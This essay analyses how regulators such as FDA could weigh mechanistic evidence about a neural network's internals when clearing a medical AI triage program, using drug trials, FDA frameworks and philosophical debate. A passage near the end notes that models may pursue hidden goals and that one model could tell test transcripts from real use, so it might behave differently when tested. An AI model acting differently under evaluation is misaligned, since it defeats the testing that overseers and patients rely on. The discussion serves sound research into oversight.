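Predicting the result in advance matters because a network has many parts to test. In the prostate study, each named set had a larger effect than all 20 random ones. An irrelevant set would do this by chance once in 21 attempts, so a company that tested 200 irrelevant features could expect nine or ten to pass. If it reported only the most impressive one, its file would look the same as that of a company that had predicted the result.

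It is harder to prove that a program does not use drains than that it does. If disabling one drain feature has no effect, that proves little, because other features may carry the same information or later layers may compensate. The company would need an explanation that covered nearly all of the program's behavior, which even the prostate study did not achieve for pattern 4. Digitally erasing drains from many X-rays is the better test of this claim, because it removes the information from every part of the network at once.

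## How drug and device regulators have weighed mechanisms before

Regulators have little experience with claims about what happens inside a neural network, but they have spent decades weighing claims about how drugs and devices work. Drug regulators came to rely mainly on trials because many treatments helped patients long before anyone could explain how, and some harmed patients despite a convincing explanation. FDA has recently given mechanisms a larger formal role, but only alongside other evidence.

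### Drugs that worked before anyone knew how

Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899. Doctors judged the drug by its results for seven decades before the British pharmacologist John Vane showed in 1971 that it blocks the production of prostaglandins, substances involved in pain, fever and inflammation.

Lithium, a treatment for bipolar disorder, is a more extreme case. The Australian psychiatrist John Cade suspected that a toxic substance in the body caused mania, and he began using lithium in experiments on guinea pigs because it made uric acid easier to dissolve. The animals became calm, and in 1949 he reported that patients with mania had improved on lithium. His theory was wrong, but controlled trials later confirmed the effect. FDA approved lithium in 1970, and its US labeling still describes the mechanism as unknown. Alex London uses drugs like these as the starting point for his argument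 against demanding explanations from medical AI.

Learning a drug's mechanism can still help researchers find new uses for it. Once they knew that aspirin stops blood platelets from clumping, they had a good reason to try it for heart attacks, which usually happen when a clot blocks an artery. But it took a trial to show that aspirin saved lives. In that trial of 17,187 patients, published in 1988, 9.4 percent of those given aspirin died of vascular causes within five weeks, compared with 11.8 percent of those given a placebo.

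### The heart drugs that raised deaths

People who have had a heart attack often develop extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. Studies found that patients with many of these beats were more likely to die suddenly, usually from a rhythm disturbance. Several drugs suppressed the extra beats, so doctors reasoned that the drugs would save lives and prescribed them widely in the 1980s, although no trial had shown this.

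The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this reasoning. Before the main comparison, each patient tried the drugs, and only those whose extra beats fell sharply could continue. The researchers then assigned these patients at random to keep taking the drug that had worked or to take a placebo. In 1991, Debra Echt and colleagues reported the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, after an average of ten months:

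| | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from rhythm disturbances | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs more than doubled the death rate, with about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The investigators continued the trial with a third drug, moricizine, which also failed. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients taking moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who were not taking it.

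The doctors were right that the drugs suppressed the extra beats, and the researchers had confirmed this in the patients they went on to study. But nobody had confirmed that suppressing the beats would prevent deaths. The beats may have been mainly a sign of a damaged heart, and the drugs, which slow electrical signals through the heart muscle, probably set off fatal rhythms of their own. Similarly, a company might prove by experiment that it had disabled the chest drain feature in its neural network, yet not know whether the altered network catches more collapsed lungs in patients without drains.

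### The dispute over evidence hierarchies

CAST became a standard example for the evidence-based medicine movement. In 1992, a working group led by Gordon Guyatt of McMaster University argued that reasoning from physiology is not a sufficient basis for treating patients. The movement's supporters rank types of evidence in hierarchies. For questions about whether a treatment helps, the Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine's 2011 hierarchy has reviews of randomized trials at the top, followed by single randomized trials, then weaker kinds of comparison and case series, and finally reasoning from mechanisms.

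The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson disagreed with this ranking. They argued in 2007 that establishing a causal claim in medicine normally requires evidence both that the supposed cause and effect are correlated and that a mechanism connects them. Each kind of evidence makes up for a weakness in the other. A correlation may come from bias or a hidden common cause, and a plausible mechanism makes those explanations less likely. A mechanism may have little overall effect because another one counteracts it, and only a comparison of outcomes can reveal this. The philosopher Donald Gillies found that researchers had needed both kinds of evidence to establish that smoking causes heart disease.

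Critics of the thesis, including the philosopher Jeremy Howick, reply that biological mechanisms are hard to identify and often only partly understood. Lithium seems to be a direct counterexample, since doctors accept that it works without knowing how. Williamson answers that the thesis requires evidence that some mechanism exists, not an account of its details. Enough large, careful trials with consistent results can provide that evidence by ruling out the other explanations. This answer saves the thesis but makes it much less demanding, because a regulator with very good trials would need no separate study of the mechanism.

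One of Russo and Williamson's own examples shows the danger of requiring a mechanism. In 1847, the Vienna physician Ignaz Semmelweis had doctors in a maternity clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution. Deaths among the mothers fell from 18.3 percent in April to 2.2 percent in June. Many doctors rejected his conclusion that handwashing prevented deaths, partly because he could not explain it in terms they accepted. In this case, Russo and Williamson's thesis accurately describes how doctors come to accept causal claims, but it is a poor rule for how they should decide, because waiting for a mechanism led to more deaths.

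### Howick's conditions and ways of grading mechanisms

Howick would accept reasoning from a mechanism as evidence under two conditions. First, the chain of steps from the treatment to an outcome that matters to patients must have no important gaps. Second, the reasoning must take into account that mechanisms are complex and work only some of the time. A treatment may act through several routes at once, and a step that usually occurs may fail in some patients.

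The case for the heart drugs met neither of Howick's conditions. It did not show that reducing extra beats would reduce deaths, and it ignored other effects the drugs might have on a damaged heart. The conditions are useful because a reviewer could have applied them before CAST's results were known. They are also very strict, and few drugs would meet them on laboratory work alone.

In 2018, Williamson and a group of philosophers and health researchers published a more detailed procedure. A reviewer writes out the proposed mechanism, searches for evidence on each step, and judges the quality of the methods and the consistency of the findings. The reviewer also looks for other mechanisms that might cancel the effect, then grades the proposed mechanism on a scale from established, through speculative, to ruled out. Since the Russo–Williamson thesis requires both a correlation and a mechanism,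 strong evidence of one cannot make up for weak evidence of the other.

The International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, formally rates the evidence about how a substance might cause cancer as strong, limited or inadequate. It can classify a substance as carcinogenic to humans without conclusive studies of human cancer. To do so, it needs evidence that the substance causes cancer in animals and strong evidence from exposed people that it acts as known carcinogens do, for example by damaging DNA. Evidence about mechanisms can also lower a substance's classification. In 1999, the agency downgraded saccharin, which had caused bladder tumors in rats, because the tumors arose through a process that depends on the composition of rat urine.

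The agency's decisions concern hazards, and a false alarm about a hazard usually does less harm than a false assurance that a treatment works. These decisions are therefore a better precedent for using mechanisms to raise or settle doubts about a product than for using them to prove a benefit.

### Mechanisms beside a single drug trial

US law requires "substantial evidence" that a drug is effective before FDA can approve it. FDA traditionally took this to mean at least two adequate and well-controlled trials. Since 1997, the law has also allowed FDA to accept one such trial plus "confirmatory evidence", and the agency has often done so for cancers and rare diseases. In February 2026, Marty Makary, then FDA's commissioner, and Vinay Prasad, then head of its biologics center, wrote that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would become the default for all drugs. They would still consider asking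 for two trials when a drug's mechanism was "nebulous, pluripotent, or nonspecific", according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026).

FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance issued in June, sets out what can count as confirmatory evidence for a single trial. FDA generally expects strong confirmatory evidence to come from other well-controlled trials, either of the same drug in a closely related disease or of similar drugs. Mechanisms help reviewers decide whether the diseases or drugs are similar enough. If no such trials exist, early studies, including those that support the drug's mechanism and dose, may be enough, but only if the single trial is highly persuasive.

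The draft discusses mechanistic evidence as confirmation in its own right only under the heading of regulatory flexibility, which FDA reserves for settings such as severe or rare diseases without good treatments. For this evidence to count, scientists must understand the disease process well, clearly understand how the drug works, and have shown that it directly targets a main driver of the disease. FDA's example is a disease caused by a defect in one gene or enzyme, treated with a drug that corrects the defect or its consequences. The evidence can come from laboratory studies or from a clinical trial that measures the drug's biological effect. The company must still provide one well-controlled trial of effectiveness and separately establish safety.

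FDA also explains why a mechanism should affect how much trial evidence it needs. The risk of wrongly concluding that a drug works depends on how likely it was to work before the trial. If *p* is that prior probability, *α* is the chance that a useless drug passes the trial, and power is the chance that an effective one passes, then:

probability that a drug that passed is useless = *α*(1 − *p*) / (*α*(1 − *p*) + power × *p*)

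The table uses FDA's common threshold of 0.025 for *α* and assumes 90 percent power. For two trials, it assumes that their errors are independent.

| Prior probability that the drug works | Useless despite passing one trial | Useless despite passing two trials |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34.5% | 1.4% |
| 10% | 20.0% | 0.7% |
| 20% | 10.0% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 2.7% | 0.1% |

A well-supported mechanism that raised the prior probability from 10 to 50 percent would cut the risk of error after one trial from 20 to 2.7 percent. This large improvement is the best argument for letting mechanisms count. But a second trial would cut the risk further, to 0.7 percent, even without the mechanism. The second trial's advantage is smaller in practice because, as FDA points out, two trials of identical design can share the same flaw. The calculation also depends on estimating the prior probability honestly, and before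 CAST many doctors would have put theirs very high.

The draft leaves companies uncertain about how widely the mechanistic route applies. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) suggests they ask FDA how it would use mechanistic evidence and biological plausibility outside the narrow field of individualized therapies.

### Treatments designed for a handful of patients

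Even one conventional randomized trial may be impossible when a drug is designed for a single patient. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, whose liver could not properly clear ammonia because of mutations in a single gene. They gave him a gene-editing drug designed to correct one of those mutations. Afterward, he could eat more protein and needed less medication.

Prasad and Makary (2025), in *FDA's New Plausible Mechanism Pathway*, announced an approach to such treatments that November, and FDA followed with a draft guidance in February 2026. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026) specifically covers gene editing and RNA-based therapies, although the general concepts may apply to other individualized treatments. The draft calls the approach a framework because it creates neither a new legal route to approval nor a lower standard.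 As Arnold & Porter describe it, a company would have to provide five things:

| Element | What the company has to show |
|---|---|
| A known cause | A specific genetic, cellular or molecular abnormality leads to the disease |
| A matching treatment | The therapy acts on that abnormality or close to it in the chain of causes |
| A known natural history | Researchers know how the disease progresses in untreated patients |
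| A confirmed hit | The therapy reached and changed its target |
| Clinical improvement | Patients did better than the disease's usual course would explain |

The last three elements prevent the mechanism from being the only evidence. CAST's drugs could have met the requirement to confirm that the drug hit its target, but not the requirement to show clinical improvement. The law still requires one adequate and well-controlled investigation plus confirmatory evidence, although the company can compare its patients with records of untreated patients instead of a randomized control group. In its June draft, FDA warns that such comparisons are prone to bias. They can support effectiveness when the disease's course is well defined, the two groups are very similar, the outcome is objective, and the effect is too large for bias to explain fully.

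FDA also expects companies to keep collecting data after approval, because so few patients will have received the treatment beforehand. This includes data on effectiveness if the benefit might fade.

The framework relies most on mechanism when a company wants to extend an approved product. A gene editor may need a different guide sequence for each mutation it corrects. Arnold & Porter report that, once FDA has licensed such a product, a company could add versions for other mutations on the basis of a "highly supported 'plausible' mechanism of action". Evidence about one version would thus help support the next, a problem that also arises when a company updates a medical AI program. FDA continued in this direction in October, when it proposed an approach to therapies for different subsets of patients with the same disease, according to *FDA unveils guidance for ‘plug and play’ gene therapies*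 (Jensen, 2026). RAPS's *FDA issues draft guidance on individualized gene editing products* reports that companies could develop several versions under a single application to begin human trials.

### What critics of the framework say

The sharpest disagreement is over which diseases qualify. In Gardner and Lim's November 2025 Politico report, *What the shutdown's end means for FDA*, Robert Steinbrook of the consumer group Public Citizen called the approach appropriate for individual patients whose diseases have well-understood causes. Penn LDI's *Refining FDA's Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026), comments to FDA by Holly Fernandez Lynch, Steven Joffe and others, similarly supports the framework for conditions that affect one or a few patients. The draft appears to impose that limit, since it asks companies to explain why a randomized trial is infeasible. But Prasad and Makary had written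 that the approach would also be available for common diseases with unmet needs, and the head of FDA's drug center said FDA would not limit it to extremely rare ones. The commenters fear that such an extension would inappropriately lower FDA's standards.

This is a strong objection. For a common disease, a company can usually find enough patients for a randomized trial, which removes the main reason for accepting a weaker comparison. Common diseases also tend to have many causes, so it is harder to know whether correcting one will help. The heart drugs in CAST treated a common condition.

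Fernandez Lynch and colleagues also object that FDA announced the policy in a medical journal before publishing a draft for comment, which they consider a breach of the agency's own rules on guidance.

Others want a wider scope. FDA received 154 comments on the draft, and RAPS reports that several groups proposed including diseases that are not extremely rare. The National Organization for Rare Disorders asked FDA to clarify that non-genetic medicines can qualify, according to an article republished by Friends of Cancer Research. Requiring a known natural history may exclude some patients the framework is meant to help, because doctors may have recorded too few cases of a very rare disease to know its usual course. But relaxing the requirement would be risky, since without that record nobody could tell whether the treatment caused a patient's improvement.

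### Physics-based models of devices

FDA's device center has its own precedent for relying on mechanisms. Companies often use computer simulations in place of some physical tests, for instance to predict whether a metal implant will crack under repeated stress. FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) is a final guidance on when to trust such a model. It applies to first-principles models, which express known physical or biological mechanisms as equations.

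FDA scientist Pras Pathmanathan explained the process in an agency webinar in January 2024. The company states a precise question, such as whether the implant resists fracture under the worst expected load, and describes how the model will help answer it. It then assesses the risk of relying on the model, which depends on how much the answer relies on the model rather than other evidence and how badly a wrong answer could hurt a patient. A model that supplements animal tests carries less risk than one that supplies the only evidence about a possibly fatal failure.

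The company plans its evidence to match that risk, and FDA recommends asking for the agency's views on the plan before carrying it out. The evidence should cover both verification and validation. Verification checks whether the software solves the model's equations correctly, which requires no real-world data. Validation compares the model's predictions with real measurements, which FDA expects even when the physics is well understood. For example, a company might use a model to predict how much an implant heats up during an MRI scan. Measuring this inside patients would be very difficult, so the company can compare the predictions with a laboratory experiment instead.

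The guidance excludes standalone machine learning, as FDA states on the web page of its research program on computational models. In a product that combines machine learning with a model built from first principles, the guidance covers only the first-principles part. For example, if a program used a neural network to outline an artery and then used the equations of fluid flow to calculate the blood pressure inside it, the guidance would apply only to the second step.

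The guidance probably excludes data-driven models because of how they are built. In the webinar, Pathmanathan contrasted models fitted to large amounts of data with models that turn existing knowledge into equations, although he acknowledged that the boundary is not always clear. An engineer can check a stress simulation of an implant against long-established physical laws, but a trained network has no equations based on such laws to check, because its behavior comes from the data. Finding a chest drain feature inside the pneumothorax program would probably not bring it under the guidance, since the program would still be data-driven.

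### The diabetes simulator

In January 2008, FDA accepted a simulator as a substitute for testing artificial pancreas algorithms on animals. People with type 1 diabetes need insulin from outside the body, and an artificial pancreas gives it automatically. A sensor measures glucose, an algorithm calculates the dose, and a pump delivers it. Developers used to test these algorithms on animals before trying them on people. The simulator came from the University of Virginia and the University of Padua, and its co-developer recounts the decision in *The FDA Accepted Uva/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Cobelli, 2022).

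The simulator contained 300 virtual patients: 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. Equations described how each patient's body absorbed meals and responded to insulin. It also reproduced the errors of particular glucose sensors and the way particular pumps deliver insulin. Developers could test an algorithm on a wide range of virtual patients and discard it if it let glucose fall dangerously low. Cobelli estimates that skipping animal testing saves years.

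The simulator models the patient's body, not the algorithm under test. Developers could run any algorithm on it, even one that nobody could explain, and judge the algorithm by the virtual patients' glucose levels. The simulator is therefore a precedent for trusting knowledge of a disease mechanism, but only an indirect precedent for trusting an explanation of how software works internally.

FDA also took a limited risk by accepting the model, because clinical trials still followed the simulations and could have revealed an error under medical supervision. The model did have gaps, and its developers later added part of the body's hormonal defense against low blood sugar, which the 2008 version had left out.

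### When a mechanism was allowed to count

The precedents differ most in what the mechanism replaced:

| Precedent | What the mechanism helped to replace | What the company still had to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmatory evidence for a drug | A second trial | One well-controlled trial showing a benefit |
| Plausible mechanism framework | A randomized control group | A confirmed hit and improvement beyond the disease's usual course |
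| Physics-based device model | Some bench, animal or clinical tests | Measurements that match the model's predictions |
| Diabetes simulator | Animal tests | Clinical trials |

In each of these cases, a mechanism replaced one identified piece of evidence, and the company still had to produce the rest, including some evidence from outcomes or real measurements.

Most of the knowledge of the mechanism also came from outside the product's regulatory file. Researchers had linked KJ Muldoon's disease to a gene long before anyone designed his treatment, and many independent groups could check that link. A company that discovers a mechanism in its own product, using its own methods, has weaker evidence until others reproduce the finding.

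The FDA also asked for evidence linking the mechanism to the result. This means improvement in the patient for gene therapies and agreement with experiments for device models.

FDA gave mechanisms the most weight where better evidence was hard to obtain or where a later stage of testing could catch a mistake. Neither reason necessarily applies to an AI product whose maker can test it cheaply on stored X-rays and sell it as soon as FDA clears it.

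## Deciding how much weight mechanistic evidence should carry

When a company can test its program cheaply on stored X-rays, a regulator might reasonably judge the program by its results and ignore how it works. Several philosophers and legal scholars defend that policy. Others would allow only models that people can interpret in medicine, or doubt that anyone can call a complex system safe without understanding how the whole system works. A proposal from May 2026 would let regulators consider mechanistic evidence but never treat it as decisive.

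### Why validation might be enough

Alex London made the best-known case for relying on validation in 2019. London notes that some drugs were known to work before anyone could explain how, and that trust in medical theories has harmed patients. For decades, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the whole breast and much of the tissue around it, because they believed that taking more tissue made the cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually showed that they were wrong. London also points out that doctors' judgment is opaque. When a patient differs from the people in a trial, a doctor adjusts the treatment from experience and often cannot say exactly how. London therefore calls a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate models "a lethal prejudice", and would limit each AI system to the tasks on which researchers have tested it.

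London also reinterprets the pneumonia study in which a model learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. The model was right about patients who receive the usual care, so a hospital could use it to find people who do badly despite that care. It would be wrong to use it to decide who can go without that care. On this reading, patients are safe if developers state which question their data can answer and test the model on that question. But someone has to notice that the two questions differ, and in the pneumonia work a readable rule alerted the researchers.

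Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a similar view that they call computational reliabilism. On this view, a doctor is justified in believing an output if the process behind it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They name four signs of such a process: verification and validation, robustness analysis (checking whether a result is an artefact of how someone built the model), a record of successes and failures in use, and expert judgment. They also argue that transparency leads to a regress. If a second algorithm explains the first, a doctor needs a reason to trust the second, which may be just as opaque.

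The regress is a serious problem for an untested heat map, but an experiment largely avoids it. If an analyst disables a feature and the model's scores for patients with chest drains fall sharply, that drop is an observed fact, however the analyst found the feature. What the feature represents may still be unclear, but further experiments can reduce that doubt.

Durán and Jongsma allow evidence about a model's internals and would accept transparency as a further sign of reliability. In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), they explain that their list of signs can grow and that some may count for more than others, but they do not propose weights. Grote finds their formal definition of reliability too weak because it only requires a reliable system to be right more often than an unreliable one, so a slight improvement on a very poor predecessor would qualify.

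In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues criticize explanations produced by training a simple second model to imitate the outputs of an opaque one. The imitation is never perfect, so its explanation may not reflect how the original model reached its output. Changing a few pixels in an image can also produce a very different explanation. They call the result "ersatz understanding". They would rather regulators ask for more clinical trials, at least for riskier devices, and let users vary the inputs to see how the output changes. But when software is used to ration scarce resources such as dialysis machines, they want its rules to be readable from the start, even if that makes it less accurate, because the procedure has to be fair.

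This criticism applies to imitations of a model. Mechanistic evidence comes from experiments on the model itself, so it avoids the problem of ersatz understanding if the experiments are sound. The objection to requiring an explanation before sale still applies, since makers might have to give up accurate models that nobody can yet explain. Babic and colleagues also accept that researchers can use approximate explanations to form and test hypotheses, and a reviewer could do something similar with internal evidence.

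The opposite error is to accept an explanation in place of testing. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel classify a system as provisional if people can explain it but nobody has fully validated it, and they consider such a system unsuitable for high-stakes use.

### Readable models for high-stakes decisions

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, agrees that explanations of opaque models are a poor safeguard but concludes that developers should build models people can read instead. Rudin would allow an opaque model in a high-stakes setting only after someone had shown that no readable model could match its accuracy. The maker of the pneumothorax program would therefore have to build a readable alternative, or at least show that capable people had tried.

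In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) argue that putting accuracy first can also be a lethal prejudice, because an accurate output helps a patient only if clinicians act on it sensibly. Experts often reject an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when they would do better by following it, and they do this more when the algorithm seems opaque. Suppose, with invented figures, that an opaque program flags 90 of 100 cancers that radiologists would otherwise miss, and that radiologists act on 80 percent of its flags. They then find 72 of the cancers. If a readable program flags only 85 but they act on 95 percent of its flags, they find about 81.

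Their reasoning is sound, but it supports testing clinicians and software together. A randomized reader study would measure the 72 and the 81 directly, and a regulator with those results would not need a general rule favoring readable models. No one can assume the 95 percent either, because experiments with heat maps and written reasons have shown that explanations sometimes lead clinicians to accept wrong advice.

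Hatherley and colleagues also cite interviews in which some pathologists said that a tool that points out suspicious areas need not be very accurate, because they would judge the areas themselves. That may be true of a tool that only directs attention, but it is less true of a triage program, which leaves an X-ray in the ordinary queue before any specialist has looked at it.

### Safety and the whole system

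Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, set a more demanding goal. They want researchers to study a trained network as biologists study an organism, by identifying its working parts, altering them, and learning how they work together to produce the system's behavior. Explanations of single outputs do not provide this kind of understanding. Without it, they argue, nobody can predict how a system will behave in situations unlike those it was tested in.

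Kästner and Crook illustrate the danger with CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Kästner and Crook say that ordinary reliability testing could not have foreseen this, and that highlighting the label would not have explained why CLIP relied on it instead of the fruit. Researchers found units inside the network that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which explained the error and made similar ones predictable. The example is relevant to radiology because X-rays often carry writing, and some of the early COVID-19 models relied on that writing.

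Kästner and Crook are right that testing cannot cover everything. Suppose ten details of an X-ray, such as a drain, a pacemaker or the use of a portable machine, might affect a program, and each is present or absent. There are 1,024 possible combinations, and testing 300 cases of each combination would take more than 300,000 X-rays.

But the CLIP example does not show that safety requires understanding the whole network. Once someone thinks of putting a label on an apple, a simple test reveals the fault. Finding a unit that responds to writing is a good way to come up with that test, and it requires much less than a complete account of the network. Kästner and Crook partly accept this, since they consider fairly abstract descriptions sufficient for some purposes and see their approach as a complement to testing.

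They also suggest that it may be reasonable to require some mechanistic explanation before society adopts a technology that would be hard to reverse. The delay could even help by giving slow political processes time to catch up. This is a weak reason to hold back a triage program, because a hospital can switch it off and return to its earlier way of ordering X-rays. If regulators required a full account of the network, makers could not currently supply one. Even the prostate study, the most thorough test so far, left about half of the network's use of one cancer pattern unexplained. Such a requirement would keep out useful programs along with faulty ones.

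### One stream of evidence among four

*The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) accepts that mechanistic evidence is relevant to whether an organization should use an AI system, but calls it a fallacy to make this evidence the deciding condition. A regulator can learn something from it about how a system works, but not whether anyone is monitoring the system or is accountable for its mistakes. The paper lists mechanistic evidence as one of four streams of evidence, along with behavioral tests, independent review, and input from experts and affected people.

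They would authorize a particular use of a system rather than the system in general, because AI can be good at one task and bad at a similar one. In one experiment, consultants with AI did better work on many tasks, but on a task beyond the AI's abilities, they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct answer than consultants without it.

Each use would have to meet six conditions. Konrad and colleagues also rate how well the rules and practices in several fields already provide for them. Their ratings for medicine, which refer mainly to FDA, are illustrative judgments rather than measurements:

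| Condition | What it means for a medical device | Rating for medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Limited domain | Permission covers a stated use, and most actual use falls within it | High |
| Independent checks | Someone other than the maker can check the outputs | High |
| Monitoring | Someone looks for failures and drift after release | Low |
| Accountability | A named party is responsible | High |
| Contestability | Affected people can obtain reasons and appeal | Medium |
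| Revocation | Set triggers lead to restriction or withdrawal | Medium |

Each condition scores 1 if it is present and well documented, and 0 otherwise. The overall result is the lowest of the six scores:

result = min(*v*₁, *v*₂, *v*₃, *v*₄, *v*₅, *v*₆)

A single zero therefore blocks authorization, so even an excellent account of a network's internals could not make up for a missing monitoring plan. The rule would have drastic effects if a regulator applied it now. Konrad and colleagues cite a 2024 review that found that the documents for only 62 of 692 AI devices included a prospective study of performance after sale, and they say such a gap would block authorization.

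The pneumothorax program could pass the rule even if it recognizes drains and misses two in five untreated patients. It could have a clear intended use, outputs that radiologists can check, a monitoring plan, a responsible maker, a complaints procedure and set triggers for withdrawal, and so score 1 on every condition. Konrad and colleagues allow for this by saying that a pass only permits a regulator to consider the system. The regulator must then weigh the four streams of evidence, and the rule includes no method for doing so.

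Part of the case against relying on internals is the 53-point gap that Basu and colleagues reported between what a probe detected and what appeared in a language model's output. That figure overstates the gap. Basu and colleagues were also working on a different problem, correcting a model by changing its internals. A reviewer only has to detect a fault, because the company can then retrain the program or withdraw the claim.

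Konrad and colleagues concede that inspecting internals may be the most direct way to detect a model that pursues hidden goals, and they call mechanistic evidence necessary where it is the only reliable signal. Hidden goals could matter in products built on large language models, though they are not a realistic worry in a program that only scores X-rays. In a 2025 study they cite, Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. A model that recognizes a test might behave differently during it, and behavioral tests would then be a poor guide to how it behaves with patients.

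### How far the comparison with drugs holds

London's argument depends on treating an AI model like a drug. Grote objects that a drug's trial results carry over to new hospitals better than a model's, because human bodies work in much the same way everywhere, while images vary with machines and staff. The difference is one of degree, since Grote acknowledges that philosophers also dispute how far drug trial results apply to patients outside the trials.

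The difference weakens London's argument less than it may seem to, because transfer is much easier to check for a model than for a drug. A hospital can run a model on a thousand of last year's X-rays before anyone relies on it, whereas it cannot try a drug on last year's patients. London already recommends testing on varied data sets and finding the conditions under which accuracy breaks down. A model therefore needs more testing in new settings than a drug does, but each test costs far less.

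Results for drugs and AI programs come from trials and tests, but knowing the mechanism can help someone predict where those results might not hold. Doctors who know that the kidneys remove a drug from the body can expect it to build up in patients with kidney disease, and can lower the dose even if the original trial included few such patients. Similarly, if experiments showed that a program's score depended on image texture that varies between manufacturers, a hospital with another manufacturer's machines would know to test the program before using it.

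### Licensing experts without inspecting their brains

Konrad and colleagues compare AI systems with surgeons. Licensing bodies let surgeons operate without a theory of how they think, relying on training, examinations, supervised practice and records of results, and they can withdraw the license. Durán and Jongsma add that doctors are responsible for how they use MRI scanners, although few could fully explain how the machines work. People are also often wrong about their own motives, so the reasons they give for their decisions are not a dependable guide. If society accepts all this, demanding an explanation of a program's internals looks like a double standard.

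There are some good reasons to hold programs to a different standard than radiologists. An examination for radiologists can be short because examiners already know a lot about how people learn. A radiologist who can recognize a collapsed lung almost certainly knows that a chest drain is a treatment for it, so nobody tests whether radiologists confuse the two. Examiners have no comparable knowledge of neural networks, which can pass the same examination by recognizing the drain. A radiologist's blind spot also affects only the patients of one hospital, where colleagues may notice it, whereas a program's blind spot is repeated at every hospital that buys the program.

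Licensing bodies may leave brains alone because no safe and informative test exists, and not on principle, as the comparison also assumes. Kästner and Crook point out that researchers have far better access to a network than to a brain, because they know every connection and can alter any part and observe the effect. Regulators do ask for internal examinations of people when these are practical and relevant. Airline pilots, for example, have to pass regular medical examinations as well as flying tests. A serious heart problem can ground a pilot who flies perfectly, even though a healthy heart does not show that someone can fly.

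### What a passed or failed check is worth

Internal evidence about the pneumothorax program would probably work in the same lopsided way. All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose that 20 percent of programs like this one rely on a serious shortcut. An internal check passes 95 percent of sound programs but also 40 percent of those with a shortcut. An external test at three hospitals passes 90 percent of sound programs and 15 percent of those with a shortcut. Among 1,000 programs, the results would be:

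| Result | With a shortcut | Sound | Chance of a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Passes the internal check | 80 | 760 | 9.5% |
| Fails the internal check | 120 | 40 | 75% |
| Passes the three-site test | 30 | 720 | 4% |
| Fails the three-site test | 170 | 80 | 68% |
| Passes both | 12 | 684 | 1.7% |
| Fails the internal check, passes the three-site test | 18 | 36 | 33% |

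The last two rows assume that the tests err independently. The same answers follow from a rule about odds:

odds of a shortcut afterward = odds before × (share of shortcut programs with this result / share of sound programs with this result)

The odds that a program uses a shortcut start at 200 to 800, or 0.25. A pass on the internal check multiplies them by 0.40/0.95, or about 0.42. A failure multiplies them by 0.60/0.05, or 12. A failure is stronger evidence than a pass because sound programs rarely fail, while programs with a shortcut often pass. Mechanistic checks are likely to miss shortcuts in practice too, because a network can carry information about drains in features that the analyst did not find.

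Failing the internal check still does not prove that a program uses a shortcut. A quarter of the programs that fail are sound, so a regulator that refused them all would lose 40 good programs out of 1,000. A good external result does not fully cancel a failure either, since one in three programs that fail the check but have good external results uses a shortcut. The sensible response is to look for the particular shortcut that the check suggested.

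The internal check would be a poor replacement for the three-site test, because 80 programs with a shortcut pass it, compared with 30 for the external test. It looks much more useful as an addition, because only 12 pass both. But that figure is right only if the two tests miss shortcuts independently, and they may well not. Hospitals everywhere use chest drains, so a program that relies on seeing drains could easily pass at all three sites. If the internal check also missed every program that the external test missed, 30 programs with a shortcut would pass both. The chance that a program passing both tests had a shortcut would then be 30 in 714, or 4.2 percent. This is slightly worse than after the external test alone, because the internal check would have removed only sound programs.

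If the internal check instead caught all 30 of the programs that the external test missed, the chance of a shortcut after two passes would fall to zero. A regulator therefore needs to know how often an internal check catches the shortcuts that external testing misses, which can differ from how often it catches shortcuts in general. Researchers could measure this by planting shortcuts that are common to all the test hospitals. Until someone does, a reviewer has little basis for treating two passes as much better than one.

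### A procedure for the reviewer

The reviewer should first write the company's claim in one sentence that is specific enough to test. The claim may be about results, such as "the program detects collapsed lungs equally well with or without a chest drain", or about the network, such as "disabling the drain feature leaves the scores unchanged". "The program looks at the lung" is too vague to test.

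The reviewer should then ask whether outcome data could settle the matter at a reasonable cost. They could in the case of drains, because anyone can see a drain on an X-ray and a few dozen untreated patients would expose a serious fault. The company should supply those results, and a conflicting experiment on the model's internals should not outweigh them. If outcome data cannot settle the claim, perhaps because there are too few patients, the reviewer should check whether the mechanistic evidence includes a prediction made in advance, matched controls and replication.

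Evidence that survives this check can affect the decision in four ways:

| What the evidence suggests | What the reviewer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A weakness that the company can test | Adds a test | A feature responds to pacemakers, so the company reports results for patients with and without one |
| A weakness that the company cannot yet test | Narrows the intended use | The score depends on texture from one maker's machines, so clearance covers only those machines for now |
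| The program handles a rare group as it handles tested patients | Supports extending the use to that group | The same lung-edge features drive the score in patients whose organs are mirrored left to right |
| Nothing that bears on the decision | Does nothing | The company shows how the network recognizes ribs |

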